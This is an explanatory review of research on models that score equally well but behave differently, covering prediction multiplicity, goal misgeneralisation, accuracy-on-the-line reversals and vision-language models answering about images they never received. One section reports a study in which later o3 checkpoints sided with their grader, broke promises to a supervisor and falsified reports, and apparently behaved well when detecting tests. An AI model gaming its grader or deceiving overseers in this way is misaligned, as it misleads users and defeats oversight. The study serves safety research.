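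The other medical experiment used ten copies of a network that classifies skin conditions. Accuracy on some skin types varied more between copies than overall accuracy did. D'Amour and colleagues tested whether accuracy on each of four skin types varied more than chance would produce, and only one type showed any sign that it did (p = 0.03). Four independent tests would produce at least one result that strong about 11% of the time by chance, so this is weak evidence, and they call it exploratory.

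The effect was clearer in language models. The researchers trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to rate how similar two sentences are. Every version's ratings had a correlation of between 0.87 and 0.90 with human ratings. The researchers then tested whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeated the test for other professions. The correlation between these gender associations and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions. Some versions therefore relied on gender stereotypes much more than others, even though their scores were almost the same.

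Retraining a model with different random seeds produces only a small part of the set of models with near-best scores. If the retrained copies behave differently on a stress test, the training data do not determine that behaviour. Other near-best models might still behave differently even if the copies agree. The test also does not identify the rule that each copy uses.

### Predictive multiplicity

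Near-best models can also disagree on the ordinary test data. Two ResNet-50 copies gave different answers for 16% of the ordinary ImageNet pictures on average, even though their accuracies were almost the same. Marx and colleagues call such disagreement between near-best models predictive multiplicity, and they measure it in two ways:

- Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the developer replaced h₀ with one other near-best model.
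- Ambiguity is the share of cases for which at least one near-best model contradicts h₀.

They illustrate both with 100 cases that have two yes-or-no attributes. The right answer is "yes" if a case has exactly one of the attributes. A linear classifier cannot represent this rule. The best it can do is one of the following four rules.

| Attributes | Cases | Right answer | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
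|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Only the second | 25 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Only the first | 25 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both | 25 | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Each model is wrong in one row, so all four are 75% accurate. Any two disagree on 50 cases, so the discrepancy is 50%. The ambiguity is 100%, because for every case at least one other model's prediction differs from model A's.

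Two models can disagree on a case only if at least one of them is wrong. The discrepancy therefore cannot exceed the sum of their error rates, which is at most 2R(h₀) + ε. In the example this limit is 50%, and the models reach it. If the best model had an error rate of 1% and the margin were zero, the limit would be 2%. High accuracy therefore limits disagreement on the test data, but not on other data, such as the pictures with moved stars and moons.

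Marx and colleagues measured both quantities on real data about reoffending. To calculate the ambiguity, they found the most accurate linear model that contradicted h₀ on each person, then counted how many of these models fell within the margin. On the COMPAS data, h₀ had an error rate of 32.7%. With a margin of one point, the discrepancy was 17%. The ambiguity was 44%, which is the share of defendants who could have received the opposite prediction from a model almost as accurate. In a related dataset on violent crime, the ambiguity was 72.9% for African-American defendants and 37.2% for white defendants.

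Adding a second criterion may still leave developers with many models to choose from. When the researchers looked for the near-best model with the smallest accuracy gap between African-Americans and other groups, 102 models were within 1% of the best on that criterion too. They recommend choosing by a second criterion only if it is a real goal, not just a way to end up with one model. They also suggest reporting ambiguity and discrepancy alongside the test error, so that the people affected can contest the choice of model.

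These exact figures are available only for simple models. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman borrowed the title of *Rashomon*, a film in which witnesses contradict one another, to describe how equally good models can offer conflicting explanations. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) estimates both measures from 100 sampled models, because searching the whole near-best set is infeasible for neural networks. Such estimates are probably too low. When Marx and colleagues sampled 1,100 linear models from the COMPAS data instead of searching the whole set, they found an ambiguity of only 10% and a discrepancy of 7%.

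*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends the measures to risk scores by counting the people whose estimated risk changes by more than a chosen amount from one model to another. Ambiguity is the share of people affected, which is also the share who would get no prediction if a program declined to make one for all of them.

### One picture from two networks

Two networks can also give the same output for every input and still compute it differently. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's response to every input.

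One of these networks draws a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing which ones to use as parents of the next generation. The researchers then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same layout but new random weights, to copy the skull. The two pictures are effectively identical.

Plotting a single neuron's response to every pixel also produces a picture, so the researchers could see how each network builds up the skull. In the Picbreeder network, the left and right halves match from an early layer onwards, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the copy, the halves match only in the final layer, and the earlier layers contain a patchwork of patterns that mostly look nothing like a skull.

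The researchers also varied one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, some weights changed the height of the mouth or made the skull wink while leaving the rest of the face intact. In the copy, changing a weight distorted the whole skull. The researchers call the copy's organisation a fractured entangled representation, fractured because the copy computes the same pattern separately for each half, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others.

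The difference remained when Kumar and colleagues looked at combinations of neurons and when they changed many weights at once in random directions. They ran these checks because the copy could have had equally orderly features spread across combinations of neurons. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general case as two representations that are equivalent on observed data but disagree under intervention.

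The experiment shows that models can produce identical outputs while working differently inside. It doesn't establish that the internals of large models are disordered in the same way, and Kumar and colleagues give only suggestive evidence that they are. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials, but got the same sum wrong every time when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. As Kumar and colleagues point out, GPT-4 may have a single procedure for adding, or several that now cover more cases.

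### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Kepler could predict the positions of planets from geometric patterns in their orbits. Newton's laws explained those patterns and also applied to other problems, such as calculating forces. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that can predict planets' positions has also learned Newton's laws.

Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would be perfect.

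In Newtonian mechanics, an orbit's state consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and it determines the orbit's future. If the model's predictions depended on this state, a little further training should teach it other quantities that depend on the state. Vafa and colleagues trained the model further on many small datasets of such quantities and tested how it extrapolated to new orbits. It often made different predictions for orbits in very similar states and similar predictions for orbits in very different states.

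One of the quantities was the force between a planet and its sun, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. After training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly. The researchers then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force depended on a single mass and not on the distance. As a control, they gave another model the true state, and the same search recovered Newton's law from that model's predictions.

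They found something similar with models trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. These models chose a legal next move about 90% of the time. But when the researchers trained such a model further to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The model had learned roughly as much about the board as it needed to predict legal moves.

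Unlike a probe (a small classifier trained on internal activations), this method tests what a model can easily learn next. A probe may find information about the state that the model never uses. But this method does not reveal how the model calculates orbits, and a poor result counts only against the specific theory tested.

The orbit data are consistent with Newton's law of gravitation, but also with other rules. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law from orbital data, using a network with his laws of motion built into its design. This design helped the network arrive at Newton's law rather than another rule that fit the data. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) describes the reason for the transformer's failure as still unclear and investigates it.

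### Agents that learned the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, a model called an agent takes actions in an environment, and training makes the actions that lead to reward more likely. The reward has the same weakness as accuracy, because agents with different goals can earn the same amount.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. It still played competently, but it had learned to go right instead of fetching the coin. This is called goal misgeneralisation, to distinguish it from cases in which an agent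 stops being competent in new conditions.

Goals other than "go right" could also explain this behaviour, such as reaching the wall at the end of the level. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases and carried on through it every time.

The training method also uses a second component, the critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. Its estimates were highest next to the wall, and the presence of a coin did not noticeably change them. Two parts of the same system had therefore learned different wrong rules from the same reward. The coin still seemed to influence the agent somewhat, because the agent missed it less often than one that could not see coins would have.

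Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent generalised correctly when it continued to learn on levels with moved coins but received no reward information there.

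It is hard to predict how much variety an agent will need. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, a mouse looked for cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they varied the cheese's position, the mouse still headed for the corner unless the positions covered quite a large area.

### Models that side with their grader

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train large language models. An automated grader scores each answer, for example by running tests on code the model has written. A model may learn to do what its developers intend, or it may learn to do whatever the grader rewards. Both kinds of model behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

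*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell such models apart. It defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, and measures it by changing those beliefs. The researchers change them by training the model further on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals that present a claim as fact.

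One such claim concerned quotation marks in Python code, where single and double marks mean the same thing. The researchers made two copies of a model. For one copy, the documents stated that the grader preferred double marks and users preferred single ones, and for the other copy they stated the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

gap = share of code with double marks in the first copy − share in the second.

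A positive gap means that the model favours the grader's preferences over users', and a negative gap means the reverse. The documents have to show these preferences in conflict, because a model that has learned only about the grader might infer that users want the same thing.

The researchers applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a single training run without safety training. They averaged the results over three features of coding style and 14 sets of coding tasks. The later versions sided more with the grader, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When the documents set two of these alternatives against each other, the gap between them changed comparatively little, so the later versions were probably not just better at absorbing the documents.

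The same method can test honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then complete the task only by using it. The documents stated either that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or that the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted the task completed.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
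|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. A second task, which pressured the model to falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose leanings they knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models in a way that taught them to cheat on coding tests. The average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points in one, up from 33 in its original version, and 15 in the other, up from 2. Højmark and colleagues also trained three models, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most tests, but the model meant to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training.

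The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), lists further limits. The trend comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and it was weaker on two of the four main sets of tasks. Training on the documents might also change a model in unintended ways. A small gap can mean either that the model is not reward-seeking or that it did not recall the documents during the task.

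### Whether internal differences matter

In most of these cases, a realistic input can bring out the differences inside the models, which some people would require before agreeing that the differences matter. A clinic may well buy a new type of camera, photographs are often blurred, and moving a coin is an ordinary change to a game. Predictive multiplicity doesn't even require new inputs, since the conflicting predictions concern people who are already in the data.

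The reply is correct about the outputs of the two skull networks. The researchers could compare every pixel, and there was no difference. Kumar and colleagues answer that the internal difference would matter when someone wants to build on the network, for example to draw a different face. Their experiments make this plausible, but they changed the weights by hand, which is not the same as training a network on a new picture.

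The orbit model is similar, because someone who only wants the positions of planets can use it safely on solar systems like those in its training data. The difference appears when someone trains it for a new task. Vafa and colleagues found direct evidence of this in Othello, where models that did better on their test were also better at learning new tasks about the board, such as predicting which player has more pieces. Developers routinely adapt models this way, so the reply has to cover realistic new tasks as well as realistic inputs.

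Reward-seeking is harder to judge. The 87% does not estimate how often o3 breaks promises in ordinary use, because nobody using it would first train it on thousands of false documents. But the grader's criteria can conflict with the user's request even without such training. In one example the researchers selected as an illustration, a user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered "4".

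The reply also depends on a developer being able to find the revealing input by testing. This is doubtful for a model that adjusts its behaviour to what it predicts the grader will prefer, since it may behave well in a test because it detects the test. Højmark and colleagues give examples of such adjustment from prompts that openly stated the grader's preference. In one, the model's reasoning was that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

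## Whether higher accuracy means less reliance on spurious correlations

A developer choosing between a model with 80% accuracy and one with 90% will pick the second, and may hope that it has learned more of the intended task and relies less on spurious correlations. Large comparisons of image classifiers seem to support that hope.

### Accuracy on the line

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models on many kinds of new pictures. Researchers had built one of the test sets, ImageNetV2, by repeating the original collection process as closely as they could. All 78 models with standard training did worse on it than on the original test pictures. But a model's accuracy on the original pictures predicted its accuracy on the new ones almost perfectly, with an r² of 1.00. For ObjectNet, another test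 set, the r² was 0.95.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to more than 3,000 models and several other tasks. The models ranged from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, and differed in size, training time and amount of training data. For models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the R² was at least 0.99 on four other collections with compatible classes. For models trained on satellite images, it was 0.98 on images from later years. This pattern, in which models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy, is called accuracy on the line.

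The line is straight only on stretched axes. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a relationship between two percentages usually bends near the top. The researchers therefore convert each accuracy p to its probit, Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Each model is then a point on a plot, and the points lie close to

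Φ⁻¹(out-of-distribution accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + b.

With a = 1 and b = −0.5, a model that scores 84.1% in-distribution scores 69.1% out-of-distribution, and one that scores 97.7% in-distribution scores 93.3% out-of-distribution. The second model's in-distribution accuracy is 13.6 points higher than the first's, and its out-of-distribution accuracy is 24.2 points higher.

Miller and colleagues proved that such a line arises in a simple case. Two classes form round clouds of points with opposite centres, and the change of conditions rescales the clouds and moves their centres in a random direction. The probit of a linear classifier's accuracy is the distance from a centre to the classifier's boundary, measured in standard deviations. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost parallel to any given boundary, so moving the centres barely changes that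 distance, and almost all of the change comes from the rescaling.

The proof requires the direction of the shift in the data to be independent of the models. This condition fails when a shortcut's correlation with the label reverses in new data, because training has already made the models rely on that shortcut.

### Why the line seemed to rule out harmful shortcuts

Suppose cows stand on grass and camels on sand in the training data, and the other way round in new data. The more a model relies on the background, the better it does on familiar data and the worse on new data, so plotting accuracy on new data against accuracy on familiar data for many such models would show a downward slope. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) cites a large study by Wenzel and colleagues that found several patterns across datasets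 but never a downward slope. If downward slopes hardly ever occur, shortcuts that help on familiar data and hurt on new data would seem to be rare.

However, the slope only compares models with one another. If all of them rely equally on the same shortcut, they all lose accuracy on new data, and the line is lower but still rises. Miller and colleagues found signs of such a shared loss. Models trained only on ImageNet lost less accuracy between CIFAR-10 and a later reproduction of it than models trained on CIFAR-10 did. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from what models learn from the CIFAR-10 training set, and part from the new pictures being harder.

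Taori and colleagues distinguish how accurate a model is on new data from how much accuracy it loses there. If one model falls from 80% to 75% on new data and another falls from 90% to 76%, the second is still more accurate, but it loses 14 points and the first loses only 5. The researchers define effective robustness as a model's accuracy on new data minus the accuracy that the trend line predicts from its score on the original data. Most models trained specifically for robustness gained little or nothing on this measure when tested on new natural pictures. Some models trained on far more data gained one or two points.

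Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. Camelyon17 is a collection of tissue images used to test whether models can detect breast-cancer metastases, and its test images come from a hospital that supplied no training data. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 pictures was also a poor predictor of accuracy on pictures with random noise added, with an R² of 0.44.

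### How a rising average can hide a falling group

Even a good fit describes only the average over the new data. Suppose we test three models, ranked from lowest to highest in-distribution accuracy, on 100 new cases. A shortcut still gives the right answer in 70 easy cases but gives the wrong one in 30 hard cases.

| Model | Accuracy on 70 easy cases | Accuracy on 30 hard cases | Accuracy on all 100 |
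|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 60% | 53% |
| Second | 70% | 50% | 64% |
| Third | 90% | 40% | 75% |

Of the three models, those with higher in-distribution scores do worse on the hard cases. Their overall scores still rise in the same order as their in-distribution scores, so from the overall scores alone the models would look like an ordinary case of accuracy on the line.

The overall score is a weighted average, so it can hide the reversal even when most cases are hard. From the first model to the third, accuracy rises by 40 points on the easy cases and falls by 20 on the hard ones. If h is the share of hard cases, the overall change is 40(1 − h) − 20h = 40 − 60h points, which is positive as long as hard cases make up less than two thirds of the data.

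### Searching for the hidden cases

In this example, somebody has already sorted the cases. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, an algorithm that looks for such cases without group labels.

1. Train many different models on the same data and measure each one's in-distribution accuracy.
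2. Run every model on every out-of-distribution example. Record the results in a matrix Z with a row for each model and a column for each example, where Z_ij is 1 if model i is right on example j and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Fix the number of examples to select, S. Give each example j a value s_j, which is 1 if it belongs to the subset and 0 if not. Model i's accuracy on the subset is then (Z_i1 s_1 + Z_i2 s_2 + …)/S.
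4. Find the values s_j for which the correlation between the models' in-distribution accuracies and their accuracies on the subset is as low as possible, after converting both to probits.

Trying every subset is impossible, since there are about 3 × 10²⁵ ways to choose even 30 cases out of 100. The researchers therefore relax the problem by letting each s_j take any value between 0 and 1. Gradient descent can then adjust all the values together to minimise

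correlation + λ(S − Σ s_j)²,

where the second term, with weight λ, keeps the total close to S. This does not guarantee the best possible subset, so a search may miss a stronger reversal.

Salaudeen and colleagues applied the method to seven test sets, using 710 to 4,200 models for each. They counted a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal. The table shows the largest subset with a reversal among the sizes they list. The rank correlation in the last column uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models cannot dominate it.

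| Test set | Correlation on all cases | Largest reversed subset | Correlation on the subset | Rank correlation on the subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays: any abnormal finding | 0.85 | 55,000 of 71,433 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments: toxic comments | 0.98 | 25,000 of 52,823 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, one new hospital | 0.99 | 35,000 of 129,838 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
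| Camelyon17, another new hospital | 0.80 | 60,000 of 146,722 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Terra Incognita: animals at a new camera site | 0.89 | 1,500 of 6,122 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| VLCS: objects in another photo collection | 0.95 | 800 of 2,656 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| PACS: objects in sketches | 0.81 | 250 of 3,929 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The table's figures come from the paper's detailed results. For the X-rays, the main text instead gives 0.86 on all images and −0.60 on the subset of 55,000. The discrepancy matters little, because a subset of 50,000 X-rays, 70% of the total, has a correlation of −0.83 and a rank correlation of −0.87.

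Salaudeen and colleagues say that using rank correlations does not change their conclusions. That is true for the X-rays, but the rank correlation is positive in two rows of the table, so those reversals probably depend on a few unusual models. For the second Camelyon17 hospital, both measures are clearly negative on a smaller subset of 15,000 images. The evidence from PACS is much weaker, and the researchers warn that such a small selection may not be informative.

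A correlation also shows the direction of a trend but not its size. If the three models in the example had scored 51%, 50% and 49% on the hard cases, the correlation would be about as negative as it is with 60%, 50% and 40%. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent" of new data. These percentages match the sizes of the smallest and largest subsets, whose correlations are far from −1. A correlation of −0.3 shows only a weak tendency for models with higher average accuracy to do worse on a subset, not that the best model on average is the worst there.

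### Whether a search would find such a subset in any data

An algorithm that searches through thousands of examples for a negative correlation might find one by chance. If the models' mistakes were random, the weaker models would happen to do better on some examples, and the algorithm would select those examples.

Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by splitting the models into three groups. They used 60% to select the examples, 20% to choose the settings and 20% to calculate the reported correlations. Examples that had favoured the weaker models only by luck would not do so again among models not used to select them.

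The held-out models still resemble the others, since a family such as ResNet contributes several sizes. In a further test on the X-rays, the researchers therefore kept each family entirely on one side of the split. The conclusion did not change, but the correlations became weaker, which suggests that part of the effect is specific to certain designs.

The correlation stays positive in random subsets of the data (0.84 for 55,000 X-rays), so using fewer examples does not by itself cause the reversal.

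Another possibility is that OODSelect simply collects difficult cases. To test this, the researchers selected the examples misclassified by the most models. They report correlations near zero for these, but the detailed results vary more. The correlation is −0.44 for the 7,500 most misclassified X-rays, compared with −0.98 for the same number chosen by OODSelect. At the second Camelyon17 hospital, the two methods give almost the same correlation for 5,000 images, −0.44 and −0.43. Difficulty may explain some of the reversal at that hospital, but it cannot explain the reversal in the large X-ray subsets, because the 50,000 most misclassified X-rays have a correlation of 0.80.

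None of these controls fully rules out mislabelling. Better models match wrong labels less often, so mislabelled examples produce a downward slope. Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) addressed this in an earlier search of the same kind, *Deconstructing Distributions*. They kept only pictures whose labels matched the predictions of a separate model trained on far more data. From these they selected 1,000 on which networks trained on CIFAR-10 became less accurate as their overall accuracy improved. When accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 60% to 80%, accuracy on the selected pictures fell by about 20 points. The fall also occurred with a network design that they had not used to select the pictures.

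This shows that correctly labelled pictures can produce a reversal, but it does not verify the X-ray labels. The X-ray collections differ in their annotation guidelines as well as their scanners and patients. A model that closely learned one hospital's definition of an abnormal finding could score lower under another hospital's definition, even if it used no shortcut.

Knowing what the selected cases have in common would help to explain why the better models fail on them. Salaudeen and colleagues found that the X-ray subset differed from the full set in patients' sex and race and in the presence of medical devices. A label for less common conditions of the lining of the lungs applied to 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set. These differences are statistically significant, but they do not identify the feature that misled the models. For the photographs, the researchers asked language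 models to describe what set the subsets apart, and got inconsistent answers. The search therefore gives stronger evidence that the better models fail on certain cases than it does about the cause.

### Vision-language models

The reversals largely disappeared when Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text. They used these models without training them on the datasets in question. Even the weakest correlations on the selected examples were positive, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. Kaplun and colleagues had similarly found that pretrained models improved on their 1,000 pictures as the models' CIFAR-10 accuracy rose.

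Salaudeen and colleagues do not take this as evidence that vision-language models resist shortcuts. A model that never trained on the first four X-ray collections could not have learned the spurious correlations specific to them, so both sets of X-rays are new to it. The datasets are public, so the models may instead have trained on all of them, in which case neither set would be new.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5-VL, and varied the share of training examples in which a spurious correlation misleads the model. As that share rose, both models got better at misleading examples of kinds they had not trained on and worse at ordinary ones. A developer who judged these versions by accuracy on ordinary examples would prefer the ones that spurious correlations mislead more often.

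### Reversals across whole test sets

Teney and colleagues used the whole test set and varied which models they compared, whereas Salaudeen and colleagues had kept the models fixed and varied the examples. They retrained only the last layer of ten networks that others had trained on Camelyon17, using ten random seeds for each network and one to ten passes through the data. Among versions of the same network, longer training tended to raise in-distribution accuracy slightly and lower accuracy at the new hospital.

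They then added about 24,000 models trained with a penalty for relying on the same features as one another. These covered a wider range of accuracies and made the downward slope obvious. In some networks, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with in-distribution accuracy and then fell.

When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the downward slopes disappeared and the points formed a vertical line, as in the study by Wenzel and colleagues. Earlier researchers could therefore have missed reversals because of the models they chose. Developers who keep only the models with top in-distribution scores narrow the range in the same way, and may discard the models that would do best on data from other distributions. Teney and colleagues also found inverse patterns, to varying degrees, on four of five further datasets, including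 Waterbirds.

They argue that the slope depends on how much conditions change. After a small change, most features remain useful, so models that were more accurate before the change are also more accurate after it. After a large change, many features that used to help lead models to wrong predictions.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identified wrong labels in the training data as another condition. They used satellite images in which the region of the world was correlated with the type of object, and trained more than 400 networks with and without added label noise. With correct labels, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rose together despite the spurious correlation. With noisy labels, out-of-distribution accuracy fell as in-distribution accuracy rose, but only among networks that had memorised every training label. Among networks that had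 not, the two still rose together, though less steeply.

To memorise a wrong label, a model has to use features that have nothing to do with the task. Suppose a linear model gives a weight of 0.1 to each of 50 such features and classifies a case correctly with a margin of 2. New conditions independently move each feature against its weight by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The total push against the correct answer averages 50 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 2.5, and the model gets the case wrong with a probability of 76%. With 100 such features, the average push is 5 and the probability is 99.9%, because the average push grows in proportion to the number of features, while its standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. Sanyal and colleagues proved a general lower bound on the error that follows the same logic.

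In their simulations with noisy labels, more training data raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy, because a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise. The satellite experiment used a noise probability of 0.5, so it shows how severe noise can cause a reversal, but not how often ordinary labelling errors do.

### How common harmful spurious correlations are

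The evidence against accuracy on the line comes from a small number of benchmarks, many of which researchers chose because they expected models to struggle on them. Nobody has drawn a random sample of real uses, and Teney and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate how often inverse patterns occur. Salaudeen and colleagues write in the conference version of the OODSelect paper that the positive correlation "can be" an artifact of averaging over different kinds of examples, but they write "is often" in another version. Their results on seven test sets support "can be" better.

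Part of the dispute is about which correlations to call spurious. Salaudeen and colleagues attribute to Wenzel and colleagues the view that a correlation is not spurious if it holds in aggregate. On that view, a cue that raises average accuracy in new places carries real information, and the errors it causes are those expected of any imperfect cue. Bell and Wang found that this criterion, generalisability, is the most common in the literature.

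Salaudeen and colleagues reply that the same bias can be in both the training data and the new data, as with the toxicity filter. A model that infers occupation from gender may score well in many countries and still be wrong about people who do not fit the pattern.

Both sides would agree on the counts in the three-model example. The third model gets 28 more easy cases right than the first, but 6 fewer hard ones. If all errors are equally serious, the third model is the better choice even though it relies more on the shortcut. If the hard cases are patients whose illness no doctor has found yet, the 6 extra errors may matter more than the 28 extra correct answers.

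## Language and multimodal models that score well without the evidence

Developers usually build a vision-language model on top of a language model already trained on a large amount of web text. The vision-language model may therefore be able to guess the answer to a question about a picture before it processes the picture.

Suppose a model is asked "Which lobe of the lung contains the tumour in this 68-year-old smoker?" without being shown the X-ray. The wording implies that there is a tumour, and general medical knowledge makes an upper lobe the best guess. The right answer option may also stand out because it is longer or more precise than the others. If the question is on the web, the model may have memorised the answer. The classifier that Gururangan and colleagues trained on hypotheses alone had to learn its clues from the dataset, whereas a pretrained model has already learned many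 of them in pretraining.

Ordinary training does little to discourage this, as Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, show. Let Q be the question, V the picture and A the answer. The lowest loss a model can reach without using the picture exceeds the lowest loss it can reach with it by

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

where H is the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the answer still is. Suppose the answer to a certain type of question is "yes" 90% of the time, and the picture always settles it. A model that gives both answers equal probability has a cross-entropy loss of 0.693. One that ignores the picture and always gives "yes" a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.325, so it has eliminated 53% of the loss without looking. If "yes" is right 99% of the time, the figure is 92%.

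Training data also rarely include questions with a missing or wrong picture, so the loss rarely penalises a model for answering without the right one.

### Images the models never received

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture an X-ray shows, without attaching any image. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were among the most capable at the time. GPT-5 then judged whether each answer mentioned the missing image or expressed any doubt. On average, the models confidently described the non-existent image more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models.

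The invented details were specific. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate, and GPT-5 wrote a normal chest X-ray report under the usual headings. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Asadi and colleagues call such a description a mirage and distinguish it from the more familiar hallucination, in which a model adds false details to its account of an image it did receive.

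The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without attaching any images. It answered with diseases, including heart attacks and skin cancer, much more often than with normal findings. The prompt falsely stated that an image was attached, so it was reasonable for the model to answer as if there were one. But a failed upload can create the same situation, and a doctor who reads only the answer could not tell that the model had received no image.

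### Benchmark scores without images

Asadi and colleagues tested how much benchmark scores depend on images by running four models on six benchmarks with the images and without them. On average, each model kept 70% to 80% of its accuracy without the images. The proportion ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and was highest on the medical ones.

These percentages overstate the role of clues in the text because they include lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about X-rays and other scans. Random guessing would score about 50% on it, and so would retain 71% of the accuracy of a model that scores 70% with images.

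Comparing the raw accuracies with chance avoids this problem. The table gives the raw accuracies of three of the models without images, calculated from the number of questions each answered correctly. MicroVQA covers microscopy, MedXpertQA-MM covers general medicine, and MMMU-Pro covers 30 academic subjects.

| Benchmark | Random guessing | GPT-5.1: without → with images | Gemini 2.5 Pro: without → with | Gemini 3 Pro: without → with |
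|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 20% | 43.8% → 61.5% | 44.9% → 63.5% | 32.1% → 68.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 20% | 43.9% → 65.5% | 49.2% → 65.9% | 37.9% → 77.8% |
| MMMU-Pro | 25% | 47.9% → 76.0% | 49.6% → 68.0% | 44.6% → 81.0% |

All nine scores without images are well above chance. This is most surprising for MMMU-Pro, because its developers had already removed the questions that text-only models could answer. But the images also matter a great deal, especially for Gemini 3 Pro, which did best on all three benchmarks with images and worst without them. On MicroVQA, it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. That gain is larger than the score without images, which conflicts with the paper's statement that the reverse was true for every model and benchmark. The counts may come from a separate run.

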